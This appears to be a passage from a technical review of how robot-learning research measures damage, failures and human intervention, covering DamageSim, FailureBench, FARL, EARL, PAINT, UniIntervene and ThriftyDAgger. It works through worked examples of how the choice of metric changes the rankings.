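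On all five tasks, the policies that used health information, through either the live bars or filtering, had higher safe completion with little loss in task completion. The paper shows these gains in a bar chart without printing the numbers. A small trial on a real arm showed the same trend. As in FailureBench, though, the same rule shapes both the training and the score. Filtering out episodes with health below 95 should therefore improve a score that requires health above 95, even if the health values are a poor guide to real damage.

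The cereal-box task shows an advantage of grading damage over a plain collision rule. The robot has to push the box in among other items on the shelf, some of them fragile. The policy trained on filtered episodes more often pushed towards a paper bag and away from the bottles and glass. A rule against touching other objects would count contact with the bag and the wineglass equally, so it would not favour pushing towards the bag.

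### GR00T's successes

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T without extra training on their tasks. They report average health over the whole rollout alongside the two completion rates. The table shows five of the eight tasks.

| Task | Task completion | Safe completion | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door (OmniGibson) | 92% | 4% | 33.55 |
| Ignite wood (OmniGibson) | 60% | 0% | 8 |
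| Pick up a scrubbing brush (OmniGibson) | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Move an item from the counter to the microwave (RoboCasa) | 20% | 20% | 29.28 |
| Turn on a stove (RoboCasa) | 88% | 8% | 0.2192 |

The paper reports 30 rollouts per task, but every completion rate is a multiple of 4%, which is consistent with 25 rollouts. If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave door in 23 of them and did so without damage in one.

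Average health shows that the strict limit is not the main reason the score is so low. If everything in a rollout stays above 95, as the looser limit requires, the rollout's average must also be above 95. The overall average on the microwave door was 33.55, so at most eight of 25 rollouts can have met the looser limit. Using that limit could therefore have raised safe completion from 4% to at most 32% on the microwave door, and from 0% to at most 8% on igniting wood. GR00T did substantial damage in most rollouts, at least by DamageSim's settings, which for the burning wood penalize a warm robot harshly.

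Moving an item to the microwave is the safest task in the table when only completed rollouts are counted, since all five were safe, but its average health across all 25 rollouts is only 29.28. If the five successes kept a health of 100 throughout, the other 20 rollouts averaged about 12. GR00T did its damage while failing, and safe completion counts harmless and destructive failures the same. Measuring how much a robot breaks requires a damage figure that includes failed attempts.

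Average health has its own weakness because it depends on when damage occurs. A glass that breaks at the first step lowers the average for the whole rollout, while one that breaks at the last step barely affects it. The stove's value of 0.2192 is probably a misprint. Two undamaged rollouts out of 25 alone would raise the average to 8, so 0.2192 is impossible on a scale of 100, and the intended value may be 21.92.

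In Balaji and colleagues' tests on the four RoboCasa tasks, the weaker model was not safer. GR00T averaged 73% task completion and 18% safe completion, compared with 17.5% and 0% for pi0, another vision-language-action model.

### Paying for damage in the reward

The health scale can also guide reinforcement learning. Balaji and colleagues subtract the damage at each step from the task reward:

$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}}),$$

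where $w$ sets how much each point of damage costs. They tried this in three ways.

| Task | Training | Safe completion without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a plate | From scratch, 100,000 steps | almost 0% | over 80% |
| Move a cup of water | Fine-tuning a cloned policy, 30,000 steps | 20% | 100% |
| Shelve a cereal box | Steering an imitation policy without changing its weights | 13% | 33% |

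The plate task shows why the penalty helps. The robot starts with the plate in its hand above the counter, and the task reward rises as the plate gets closer to its target. Dropping the plate is the quickest way to get it there, and the policy trained on the task reward alone learned to drop it. With the penalty, the robot learned to set it down gently. Dropping the plate and setting it down both reach the target, so the penalty only had to make setting it down score higher. It didn't have to outweigh the reward for success. A task that can't be done without some damage would be a harder test.

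In the cup task, the original policy already completed every attempt, so all the improvement was in safety. The graded penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because training also used a yes-or-no rule that ended an episode with a large extra penalty whenever an object's health reached zero. The cereal-box result is weaker. At 30 rollouts, safe completions rose from four to ten, which could partly be luck.

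Balaji and colleagues also describe a constrained Markov decision process with damage as the cost, but their experiments all use the penalty.

### What a health value leaves open

Grading damage helps a designer decide which accidents matter. Under a yes-or-no count, a policy that scuffs ten pans scores ten times worse than one that smashes a single laptop. Health values show how severe the damage is, so the designer can choose a limit that suits the purpose.

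It is less clear how far to trust the values, because people set the thresholds by hand. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that DamageSim only needs to be a reasonable stand-in for unsafe contact, which users can tune without special expertise. They also suggest that language models could supply the settings. A rough stand-in may well be enough for training a robot to be gentler, but it is riskier for a published score, since raising the robot's threshold from 70 to 90 newtons could reclassify many unsafe wipes as safe. None of the experiments compares a predicted loss of health with what happens to a real glass under the same load, so there is no independent check on the numbers.

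Rescoring recorded rollouts with other thresholds, as *SafeVLA-Bench* allows, is a fairly easy partial remedy. DamageSim does not change the simulated physics, so rescoring would work there for any policy that neither observes health nor stops when health runs out. If two methods ranked in the same order at every threshold, the exact settings would matter little.

Health measures damage, so it doesn't show whether a person has to intervene. An unbreakable bottle that rolls out of reach keeps a health of 100. The simulation doesn't register the need for help either, because a wineglass with zero health stays in one piece and the robot can still shelve it. To count failures that need human intervention, a designer would have to add a second rule, for instance that a person must replace any glass whose health reaches zero and retrieve any object beyond the arm's reach.

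The structural definition of failure doesn't supply that rule. Nothing in DamageSim restores health, so if health is part of the state, every scratch puts the robot in an irreversible state.

### Borrowing limits from safety standards

Published force limits are a possible alternative to a designer's judgement for setting thresholds, but the best-known ones for robots cover contact with people. Kim and colleagues name ISO 10218 and ANSI/RIA R15.06 among the industrial protocols for physical safety. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 took over much of its content. ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure of contact for different parts of the body, and treats a brief knock, from which a hand can recoil, differently from clamping the hand against a surface. DamageSim similarly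 weights impacts and squeezing separately, so a simulated person could fit into its framework quite naturally.

Two obstacles remain even for people. DamageSim adds up forces but ignores contact area, so it can't apply a pressure limit. It calculates the same load for a fingertip and a screwdriver pressing equally hard. Simulated contact forces also depend on the physics engine's time step and how it models stiffness, so 100 newtons in the simulator may not correspond to 100 newtons on a sensor.

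These standards offer very little for the objects in OopsieBench. Their contact limits protect people, but a grip that doesn't hurt a hand can still crush an egg, and a pan can withstand far more force than a hand should. The standards also don't specify how much water ruins a laptop. The robot's own damage threshold could come from the load ratings of its joints, but thresholds for household objects would have to come from tests, such as pressing eggs and dropping glasses until they break. Because eggs vary, testing them would give a range of breaking loads, and a benchmark could report safe completion at both ends of that range.

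## Counting failures during training

A yes-or-no failure rule is applied at every step, so a training run of a million steps produces a million labels. To turn these labels into a score, researchers have to choose what to count and what to divide the count by. Either choice can change the gap between two methods' scores, and sometimes which method ranks higher.

### Steps, events and episodes

Suppose a 500-step episode of the pushing task continues after a failure, and the boundary is within the arm's reach. The puck crosses the line at step 100, and the arm drags it back at step 120. It crosses again at step 300, slides out of reach and stays there. The episode has 220 failure steps and two failure events (unbroken runs of failure steps). It counts as one failure episode, and a person has to fetch the puck once.

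Counting events requires a rule for when one ends and the next begins. If an arm trembles against a vase, contact may start and stop at alternate steps, and a simple program would record ten events where a person would see one. A designer can prevent this by requiring a minimum gap between events, but the count then depends on the length of the gap.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose another measure, the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps. For a single episode, this is the longest unbroken run of failure steps, and it equals 200 in the example. They object that total cost treats rare, severe events the same as frequent, mild ones. Twenty brief touches on a vase and one 20-step shove both have a total cost of 20, but their longest runs are 1 and 20. Duration is only a rough guide to severity because a glass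 can shatter in a single step.

Some failures are long. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) ran one trained policy per task for 40 episodes and plotted how the cost built up. In the navigation tasks, the episodes with the highest cost accumulated violations over large parts of the run. A count of failure episodes would weight each of them the same as an episode with one bad step.

### While learning and afterwards

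FailureBench counts failures over the whole of online training, so the total does not measure how often the finished policy fails. Two robots could each have 1,000 failure episodes, even if one had 900 of them in the first 100,000 steps and very few after that because it learned to avoid them, while the other kept failing about once every thousand steps until the end.

Final results can also omit failures that happened during training. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how far a method's cost exceeds the permitted limit on average during training, as a fraction of that limit. On a task called Humanoid Velocity, every method met the limit by the end, but all except one had exceeded it while learning. This measure would need changing to count broken glasses, because it ignores failures within the limit and is undefined when the limit is zero.

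*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the total number of violations and the point in training by which 90% of them have occurred. That point would come after 10% of training for the first robot above and 90% for the second. An early point can also result from a very large number of violations at the start, so it is informative only alongside the total.

Failure rates change during learning, so the number of failures per step still depends on the interaction budget. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves that, for its algorithm and a suitably tightening safety threshold, cumulative failures after $T$ steps grow no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to a constant that depends on the number of states and actions. Suppose a method follows this curve exactly and fails 1,000 times in its first million steps. After four million steps it will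 have failed 2,000 times, so longer training alone will have halved its average rate to 500 failures per million steps.

Other researchers compare failures with what the robot achieved. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) plots return against the cumulative number of violations, which shows how well a robot performs after a given number of them. Raising the penalty for a violation substantially reduced violations but slowed learning. *Recovery RL* (2020) compares violations with task successes and reports that, in simulation, its trade-off between them was 2 to 20 times more efficient than that of earlier methods.

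### How FARL tries to prevent failures

Li and colleagues published FailureBench together with a method called FARL (failure-aware offline-to-online reinforcement learning). FARL extends *Uni-O4* (2023), an offline-to-online method with no mechanism for avoiding failures. It adds a safety critic, which estimates the risk of a coming failure, and a recovery policy, which takes control when that risk is too high. FARL takes the split between a task policy and a recovery policy from *Recovery RL*.

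FARL's safety critic is a world model, a set of networks that predict what will happen if the robot acts in a certain way. At each step, the program goes through the following procedure:

1. The task policy proposes an action $a_t$ for the current state $s_t$.
2. An encoder $h_\theta$ compresses the state into a shorter list of numbers, $z_t = h_\theta(s_t)$.
3. One network, $C_\theta$, predicts the failure cost of the action, and another, $d_\theta$, predicts the next compressed state, $z_{t+1} = d_\theta(z_t,a_t)$.
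4. A decoder $S_\theta$ turns $z_{t+1}$ back into an ordinary state, from which the task policy chooses its next imagined action. The program repeats the prediction up to step $t+H$.
5. The program uses the predicted costs to estimate the $H$-step sum in FARL's safety constraint:

$$\hat{C}_H = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\, C_\theta(z_i,a_i).$$

If $\hat{C}_H$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes an action from the recovery policy, and the check repeats at the next step. The task policy learns from both kinds of action, while the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed throughout online training.

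Both fixed parts need their own data. For each FailureBench task, Li and colleagues use 120 trajectories in which a scripted controller steers away from a near-failure. To train the world model to recognise failures, they also run the pre-trained policy with added noise and keep the trajectories that fail, yielding 20,000 to 200,000 transitions. The world model learns to predict rewards as well as failures, partly to stop it from overfitting to failure patterns.

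The failures in those recordings happen before the million-step count begins. If each recorded trajectory lasted 100 steps and contained one failure, the recordings would contain 200 to 2,000 failures, comparable to the number FARL has during training. On a real table, someone would have to clear up after these failures too, so a full count of FARL's failures would include them.

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that replacing risky actions improves learning. If $p_{\text{risk}}$ is the chance that the task policy proposes a risky action, and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ is the chance that the recovery policy's action is unsafe, FARL's improvement exceeds the baseline's by at least

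$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{risk}}]\;\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}}) - O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}}).$$

Here $\delta$ is how much better safe actions are than risky ones for the task, and the proof assumes that it is positive. This assumption is reasonable for pushing a puck, because a lost puck can't reach the target. It is less obviously reasonable for the vase, because the quickest route to the goal may well brush against the vase. The result concerns task performance and, unlike the theorem in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, doesn't limit the number of failures.

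### Failure episodes in a million steps

Across the four FailureBench tasks, FARL had an average of 43.6% fewer failure episodes than Uni-O4 during a million steps of fine-tuning. The largest reduction was 65.8%. Li and colleagues report larger gains in Bounded Soccer, where the ball rolls, and in Obstructed Push, where the robot has to avoid the vase. Almost half of FARL's remaining failures came from Fragile Push Wall, so the percentage reduction in total failures may differ from the average across tasks.

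They also tested two variants of FARL. One replaces the world model with the safety critic from *Recovery RL*. The other keeps the world model but replaces the recovery policy with a planner. The planner samples many action sequences, discards those that the world model predicts to be unsafe, and picks the one with the highest expected return from those left.

| Task | FARL | Recovery RL critic | Planning |
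|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

FARL had the fewest failure episodes on every task, but its lead varied. In Bounded Soccer, the Recovery RL critic led to 92% more failures than FARL, and planning led to 130% more. In Obstructed Push, the differences were only 14% and 16%, well within the variation between FARL's training runs.

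Li and colleagues conclude that predicting a sequence of future states gives better warnings than estimating the risk directly. The soccer result supports this, though the comparison changes more than one thing. The Recovery RL critic is a simpler network and looks ahead indefinitely, whereas FARL looks only $H$ steps ahead. The two also add up risk differently. The Recovery RL critic learns

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

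where $c_t$ is 1 at a failure step and 0 otherwise. Once $c_t$ is 1, the second term disappears, so only the first failure step counts. FARL's sum includes every predicted failure step. Say there is a 2% chance that the puck crosses the line at the next step and stays there. Without discounting, the Recovery RL critic puts the risk from this event at 0.02, while FARL with $H=10$ puts it at 0.20. The same threshold would therefore make FARL more cautious about lasting failures.

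Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting policy with three established safe-learning methods (PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CPO), but they report only the returns for these methods, not the failure counts. They therefore show that FARL has fewer failures only in comparison with a method that makes no attempt to avoid them and with variants of FARL itself.

### How long an episode lasts

The failure count for Fragile Push Wall implies an average of at most 295 steps per episode, a low average for Meta-World. The sample code in Farama Foundation's *Evaluation*, a guide from the benchmark's maintainers, runs episodes of up to 500 steps. EnvPool, a package for running simulations in parallel, has the same maximum for every official task. If every episode lasted 500 steps, a million steps would contain only 2,000 episodes, but six of the twelve numbers in the ablation table are above 2,000.

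Either FailureBench has a shorter maximum episode length, called the horizon, or something ends its episodes early. Li and colleagues don't specify the horizon. The tasks come from Meta-World, but Meta-World tasks don't always have a 500-step horizon. Another software package gave them 150 steps until *Fix*, a correction to that package, raised the horizon to 500. With 150-step episodes, all twelve numbers would be possible without any early endings.

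FARL's returns are evidence for the longer horizon only if FailureBench keeps Meta-World's current maximum reward of 10 per step. McLean and colleagues describe an older reward that starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step in a pick-and-place task. With that reward, four steps could be enough to produce even FARL's highest return, 4,594 in Bounded Push. A 500-step horizon with failures that end the episode may still be the most likely explanation, but the published numbers aren't enough to prove it.

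### More episodes, more chances to fail

Early endings matter because they let a failing robot start again sooner. Suppose that a full episode lasts $L$ steps, that a failure ends it at step $\ell$, and that each episode fails with probability $p$. The average length is $p\ell+(1-p)L$, so the expected number of failures in $N$ steps is approximately

$$F = \frac{Np}{p\ell+(1-p)L}.$$

Suppose an episode lasts $L=500$ steps without a failure and $\ell=100$ steps with one. If the chance of failure per attempt is $p=0.5$, the average episode lasts 300 steps, so a million steps contain about 3,333 episodes and 1,667 failures. If a better method halves $p$ to 0.25, the average length rises to 400 steps, and a million steps contain 2,500 episodes and 625 failures. The chance of failure per attempt has fallen by 50%, but the number of failures has fallen by 62.5%, because the better method also makes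 fewer attempts in the same number of steps.

The choice of denominator gives several answers for the same improvement:

| Failures divided by | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.25$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Millions of steps | 1,667 | 625 | 62.5% |
| Hours of motion, at five steps per second | 30 | 11.25 | 62.5% |
| Successes, if every other episode succeeds | 1.00 | 0.33 | 67% |

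Failures per hour, per episode and per success are all correct measures, but they suit different purposes. Someone who has to look after the robot for a working day needs failures per hour, preferably with the time spent on resets included. Someone who wants to know whether the policy has become safer needs failures per episode. For a factory that needs a fixed number of finished parts, failures per success would be more useful.

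The same arithmetic applies to FARL's results. If the baseline failed in half of its episodes under these assumptions, a 43.6% fall in failures per million steps would mean the failure probability fell from 0.50 to 0.34, or by about 32%. In Fragile Push Wall, the Recovery RL critic's count is 25% higher than FARL's. With the same values of $L$ and $\ell$, those counts correspond to failures in 79% of the Recovery RL critic's episodes and 72% of FARL's, a relative difference of only 9%. The true figures depend on when the collisions happened, but episodes ending early could account for much of the gap in counts.

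Delaying a failure also improves the score. If $p$ stays at 0.5 but the failure moves from step 100 to step 250, the count falls from 1,667 to 1,333, although the same fraction of attempts fail. A recovery policy could have this effect if it repeatedly pulled the puck back from the edge before losing it. Someone watching the robot would intervene less often, but the robot would be no more likely to finish the task.

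Ending episodes at success has the opposite effect on the failure count. Farama Foundation's procedure stops a test episode as soon as the robot succeeds. If training did the same, a faster robot would start more episodes and have more chances to fail. Suppose 10% of episodes fail, each at step 100. A million steps would then contain about 270 failures for a robot that takes 400 steps to succeed and 1,000 for one that takes 100, although both have the same number of failures per success.

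### Failures that last

If an episode ends at its first failure, the counts of failure steps, failure events and failure episodes are equal, so the only choice is whether to divide by total steps or total episodes. If episodes always run to their full length, every method completes the same number of episodes in a million steps, so that choice doesn't affect comparisons of failure episodes. It then matters much more whether failure steps, events or episodes are counted.

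Two hypothetical methods each run for 2,000 episodes of 500 steps in Bounded Push. Method A loses the puck in 10% of its episodes, always at step 100, and never gets it back. Method B lets the puck cross the line twice in 40% of its episodes, but drags it back after five steps each time.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure episodes | 200 | 800 |
| Failure events | 200 | 1,600 |
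| Failure steps | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Failure episodes per episode | 10% | 40% |
| Failure steps per step | 8% | 0.8% |
| Longest run of failure steps, averaged over all episodes | 40 | 2 |
| Times a person has to fetch the puck | 200 | 0 |

Method A is four times better than method B when failures are counted per episode, but method B is ten times better when failure steps are counted. Counting failure steps gives the more useful ranking here because method B never needs human intervention.

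For a fragile vase, by contrast, the number of failure episodes would be the better measure. Suppose that every contact breaks the vase and that the program replaces it only between episodes. If method A's arm leans on the pieces for 400 steps, someone still has to replace only one vase. If method A breaks 200 vases and method B breaks 800, the number of failure episodes equals the number of vases someone has to replace, while counting failure steps would make method B look better even though it breaks more vases.

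FailureBench's simulated results count failure episodes, which suits the vase and any puck the arm can't retrieve. For the real arm, Li and colleagues plot "failure state-action pairs", which are failure steps, so percentage reductions in the two settings aren't directly comparable. Publishing the first and last step of every failure and every episode would let readers calculate any of these measures.

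## Counting human help

Researchers who measure human help separately from failures use the word "intervention" for several different things.

| Kind of help | What the person does | Possible measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Returns the robot and objects to a starting state | Number of resets | How long each reset takes, and how long the robot was stuck before it |
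| Request for help | Answers a call from the robot | Number of requests | Failures that the robot didn't detect |
| Takeover | Controls the robot in place of its policy | Number of takeovers, or share of steps under human control | The number omits their length, and the share omits how often they interrupt the person |
| State label | Judges whether a recorded state is a failure | Number of labels | The time each judgement takes |
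| Monitoring | Watches in case something goes wrong | Hours on duty | Whether the person can do other work at the same time |
| Demonstration | Performs the task for the robot to copy | Number of demonstrations | Practice, discarded attempts and setting up |

One incident can involve several kinds of help. When a robot loses its puck and calls for help, a person may put the puck back, steer the arm for a few seconds and then label the recorded states. Depending on the counting rules, this is one intervention or several.

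### One log, two rankings

Suppose two methods each run for 10,000 steps at ten steps per second, or 1,000 seconds. With method A, the operator takes over four times for 50 steps each and stops the robot twice for 30-second resets. With method B, the operator takes over once for 400 steps.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of robot steps under human control | 2% | 4% |
| Number of interventions | 6 | 1 |
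| Hands-on time | 80 s | 40 s |
| Robot running time per intervention | 167 s | 1,000 s |
| Time on duty, if somebody watches throughout | 1,060 s | 1,000 s |

Method B is better by every measure except share of steps, where method A is better. The step counter stops while the person rearranges the scene, so the share excludes the two resets, which make up three-quarters of method A's hands-on time.

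The ranking by hands-on time depends on how long a reset takes. Method A would need less hands-on time than method B if each reset took less than 10 seconds. A requested reset on Telrandhe and Sharma's arm took 8.8 seconds. At that speed, method A would need 37.6 seconds and method B 40. If somebody has to watch the robot throughout, the two methods take almost the same amount of human time, because watching takes far longer than helping.

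### Resets on a fixed schedule

Sharma and colleagues made resets rare in their benchmark, EARL (Environments for Autonomous Reinforcement Learning). Five of its six simulated tasks involve manipulation, including closing a door, inserting a peg and moving a mug to a marked spot. The simulator resets the scene once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task. If a real robot took ten steps per second, a person would have to reset the scene roughly every 3 to 11 hours.

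Every method gets the same schedule, so the number of resets is part of the set-up and not a result. EARL compares what the methods achieve with equal help, using two kinds of evaluation. In deployed evaluation, the researchers pause every 10,000 training steps and run the current policy ten times from ordinary starting positions. Adding up these results over the whole of training rewards methods that learn early. Continuing evaluation has no separate tests and uses the average reward per step during training:

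$$\bar r(h) = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=0}^{h} r(s_t,a_t).$$

Deployed evaluation suits a robot that finishes learning before it starts work, while continuing evaluation suits one that learns on the job, such as a cleaning robot whose owner cares how clean the house is while it learns.

The two evaluations can give conflicting results, as in the door and mug tasks. In both tasks, the reward at each step is 1 if the goal condition holds and 0 otherwise.

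| Method | Door: final policy | Door: reward per training step | Mug: final policy | Mug: reward per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.00 | 0.373 | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| Forward-backward (a second policy undoes the task) | 1.00 | 0.329 | 0.94 | 0.005 |
| R3L (a second policy disturbs the scene) | 0.54 | 0.369 | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| VaPRL (the algorithm chooses starting points for practice) | 0.94 | 0.574 | 0.98 | 0.009 |
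| Ordinary reinforcement learning with frequent resets | 1.00 | – | 0.80 | – |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the final policy never closed the door in tests, although the door was shut for about 37% of the training steps. The forward-backward method produced a perfect final policy but earned no more reward during training. Sharma and colleagues explain that an ordinary learner gets the most reward by staying at the goal, while the other methods encourage exploration.

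Rare resets severely reduced scores on peg insertion. No method scored above 0.02 on EARL's schedule, while the final policy scored 1.00 with resets about a thousand times as frequent. A more controlled experiment varied only the interval between resets, from 1,000 to 200,000 steps, but neither of its tasks, a running figure and a swimming fish, involved manipulation. Performance on both fell sharply as resets became rarer. A change to the learning update largely solved the problem for the runner, which can keep improving its gait without returning to where it started. It did not help the fish, which has to leave its target before it can practise reaching it again.

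Training with few resets helped the policy handle varied starting positions in the mug task. When the task started from positions spread evenly over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while VaPRL's lost only 2%. VaPRL had already dealt with many different positions during training.

A fixed reset schedule also hides how long the robot is stuck. If resets come every 100,000 steps and a peg falls off the table 2,000 steps after one, the robot spends the next 98,000 steps without a peg. The log shows one reset, the same as if the robot had practised usefully the whole time.

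### Letting the robot ask

Xie and colleagues kept EARL's schedule for the mug and peg tasks, with resets every 200,000 and 100,000 steps, but also let the robot ask for an earlier one. Their algorithm, PAINT, works as follows:

1. The robot practises while a classifier estimates at each step whether the state is still reversible, meaning that the robot could get back to where it started.
2. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot requests a reset. It can keep exploring at random until help arrives, which provides more examples of stuck states.
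3. The person resets the scene and labels the states recorded since the last reset, halving the stretch left to search with each check.
4. The program retrains the classifier on all the labels so far.

Nobody has to watch between requests. To compare methods by the help they need, Xie and colleagues define intervention-efficiency as

$$\mathbb{I} = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\big),$$

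where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expected return of the best possible policy and $\pi_k$ is the policy learned after $k$ interventions. Each term is the remaining shortfall, so a lower total is better. If the best policy scores 1 and a method scores 0, 0.5, 0.8 and then 1 after zero, one, two and three interventions, its total is $1+0.5+0.2=1.7$. A method that scores 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 has a total of 2.5. The formula ignores how many steps the robot takes between interventions, so a very slow learner can still do well.

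PAINT needed about 80 resets on the mug task and 124 on the peg task, or roughly one every 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. One of these, Leave No Trace, triggers a reset whenever the robot fails to return to its starting state, even if it could still have returned later.

MEDAL, which trains a second policy to bring the robot back to states from the demonstrations, used only 10 interventions. It has no rule for requesting help, so it relied on the scheduled resets, and it made little progress on the task. Ranked only by number of resets, it would have been the best method. Intervention-efficiency is harder to apply to MEDAL because the formula requires a policy for every $k$, and there is none after the tenth intervention. In Xie and colleagues' plot of success against interventions, MEDAL's curve ends near the origin.

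The labels are a second kind of help, and the reset count doesn't include them. PAINT used an average of 1,021 labels on the mug task and 2,083 on the peg task, or about 13 and 17 per reset. That fits the halving search, since finding one point among 25,000 states takes about 15 checks. At 8.8 seconds per reset, the mug task's 80 resets would take about 12 minutes. A program supplied the labels in the simulation, but if a person spent five seconds on each one, labelling would add another 85 minutes and be most of the work.

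In Xie and colleagues' maze, resets came every 500 steps regardless of the method, so PAINT could reduce only the number of labels. It used 3,260, while the safe-learning methods in the same test needed 200,000, one for every step.

The number of requests also depends on how well the robot detects that it is stuck. Xie and colleagues warn that if the robot doesn't encounter irreversible states until late in training, the classifier may make mistakes that greatly delay the next request. A robot can therefore have a low request count because it stays stuck without asking for help.

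### The share of steps under human control

In some recent work on real robots, the person does more than reset the scene. HIL-SERL, a widely used method of this kind, has an operator watch the arm during reinforcement learning and take over to correct it. The arm then learns from both the operator's actions and its own. The usual measure is

$$\text{intervention rate} = \frac{\text{steps under human control}}{\text{all robot steps}}.$$

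*UniIntervene* (June 2026) tried to automate most of these corrections. Its program estimates the robot's progress, and when progress stalls, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising state from earlier attempts. The operator can still take over when necessary. *UniIntervene++*, published by the same laboratory in October, uses a program that learns during training whether to leave the policy in control, steer the arm back towards a successful demonstration or run a controller built for the task. Each paper reports averages over five tasks on a UR7e arm, and three of the tasks appear in both papers.

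| Method | Success, June | Human-controlled steps, June | Success, October | Human-controlled steps, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| HIL-SERL with failure-aware recovery | 77% | 24.6% | – | – |
| AutoSERL (corrections based on one demonstration) | – | – | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.67% | 0.77% |

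The second row shows an adaptation of Li and colleagues' failure-aware method that uses an image classifier to predict failures. It reduced human control by almost a third, but success fell by four percentage points. In June, UniIntervene reported a 57% reduction in human control compared with HIL-SERL. It also reported an 8.6% improvement in success, but this is relative to HIL-SERL's 81%, so the difference is seven percentage points. That difference is based on 20 test episodes per task and could be partly luck.

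UniIntervene++ had by far the lowest human share, mainly because its program took over corrections from the operator. Human and automated corrections together controlled the arm for 56.04% of the training steps, slightly more than the operator's share with HIL-SERL. However, as the robot improved during training on a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%.

UniIntervene++ still greatly reduces hands-on time. Training on USB insertion took 18,000 steps, or about 29 minutes. At UniIntervene++'s intervention rate of 0.96% on this task, the operator controlled the arm for about 17 seconds. At HIL-SERL's rate of 51.68%, the operator would control it for about 15 minutes over the same number of steps. But human takeover remained available as a safety measure throughout. If this required a person to sit beside the arm, that person was occupied for at least 29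 minutes with either method.

Automating corrections can also shift human work to before training. UniIntervene++ uses a controller that combines movements, grips and pauses based on estimated object positions, and someone has to prepare and test it for each new task. When the researchers removed this controller and allowed no human correction, success fell to 0% on both tasks they tried. The 0.77% figure excludes this preparation, the demonstrations and any resets between episodes.

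The average rate gives each task equal weight, although the longest training run had more than four times as many steps as the shortest. To find the total amount of human control, a reader would have to multiply each task's rate by its number of steps and add the results.

### The cost of switching and watching

A takeover costs more than the time spent moving the robot, because the operator has to stop other work, understand the situation and return to the earlier task afterwards. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, include this cost in their measure of operator burden:

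$$B = C\,(L+I).$$

Here $C$ is the expected number of takeovers in an episode, $L$ is the time lost switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average number of human actions per takeover. Both $L$ and $I$ are in time steps.

ThriftyDAgger learns by imitation and calls the operator when the robot is in an unfamiliar state or seems unlikely to finish the task. It was tested on a simulated task in which an arm has to place a ring over a cylinder. In HG-DAgger, one of the methods it was compared with, the person decides when to take over, while in the other three the robot decides.

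| Method | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger had the fewest takeovers but the most human actions, because each takeover lasted longer. Whether its burden was lower depends on the switching time $L$. The human actions per episode equal $C\times I$, so the burden is $0.88L+43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger and $1.49L+20.3$ for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore has the lower burden when $L$ is above about 38 steps. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, this would be about four seconds, a plausible time for an operator to put down other work and take in the scene. Compared with SafeDAgger, which interrupts the operator much more often, ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden when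 $L$ is above only about eight steps.

The takeover and action counts cover only successful episodes. Hoque and colleagues excluded failed episodes because these run until the time limit and would distort the averages. This also leaves out the help people gave in those episodes, which someone planning staffing would want to include. The paper's supplement gives totals for all episodes.

The burden formula doesn't include monitoring. This omission matters most for HG-DAgger, because the operator has to watch constantly to know when to step in. In one study, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots for 350 time steps. When the robots requested help themselves, participants could play a card-matching game between requests. With HG-DAgger, they were told to watch the robots throughout and not play the game.

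| Per session | HG-DAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198.0 | 219.5 | 179.4 |
| Tasks completed by the robots | 5.1 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | no game | 20.9 | 33.0 |

HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger completed the same number of tasks with almost the same number of takeovers, and HG-DAgger required slightly fewer human actions. But participants using LazyDAgger also found about 21 pairs of cards, while those using HG-DAgger had no time for anything else. A log of takeovers and their lengths would not show this difference.

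### One person, many robots

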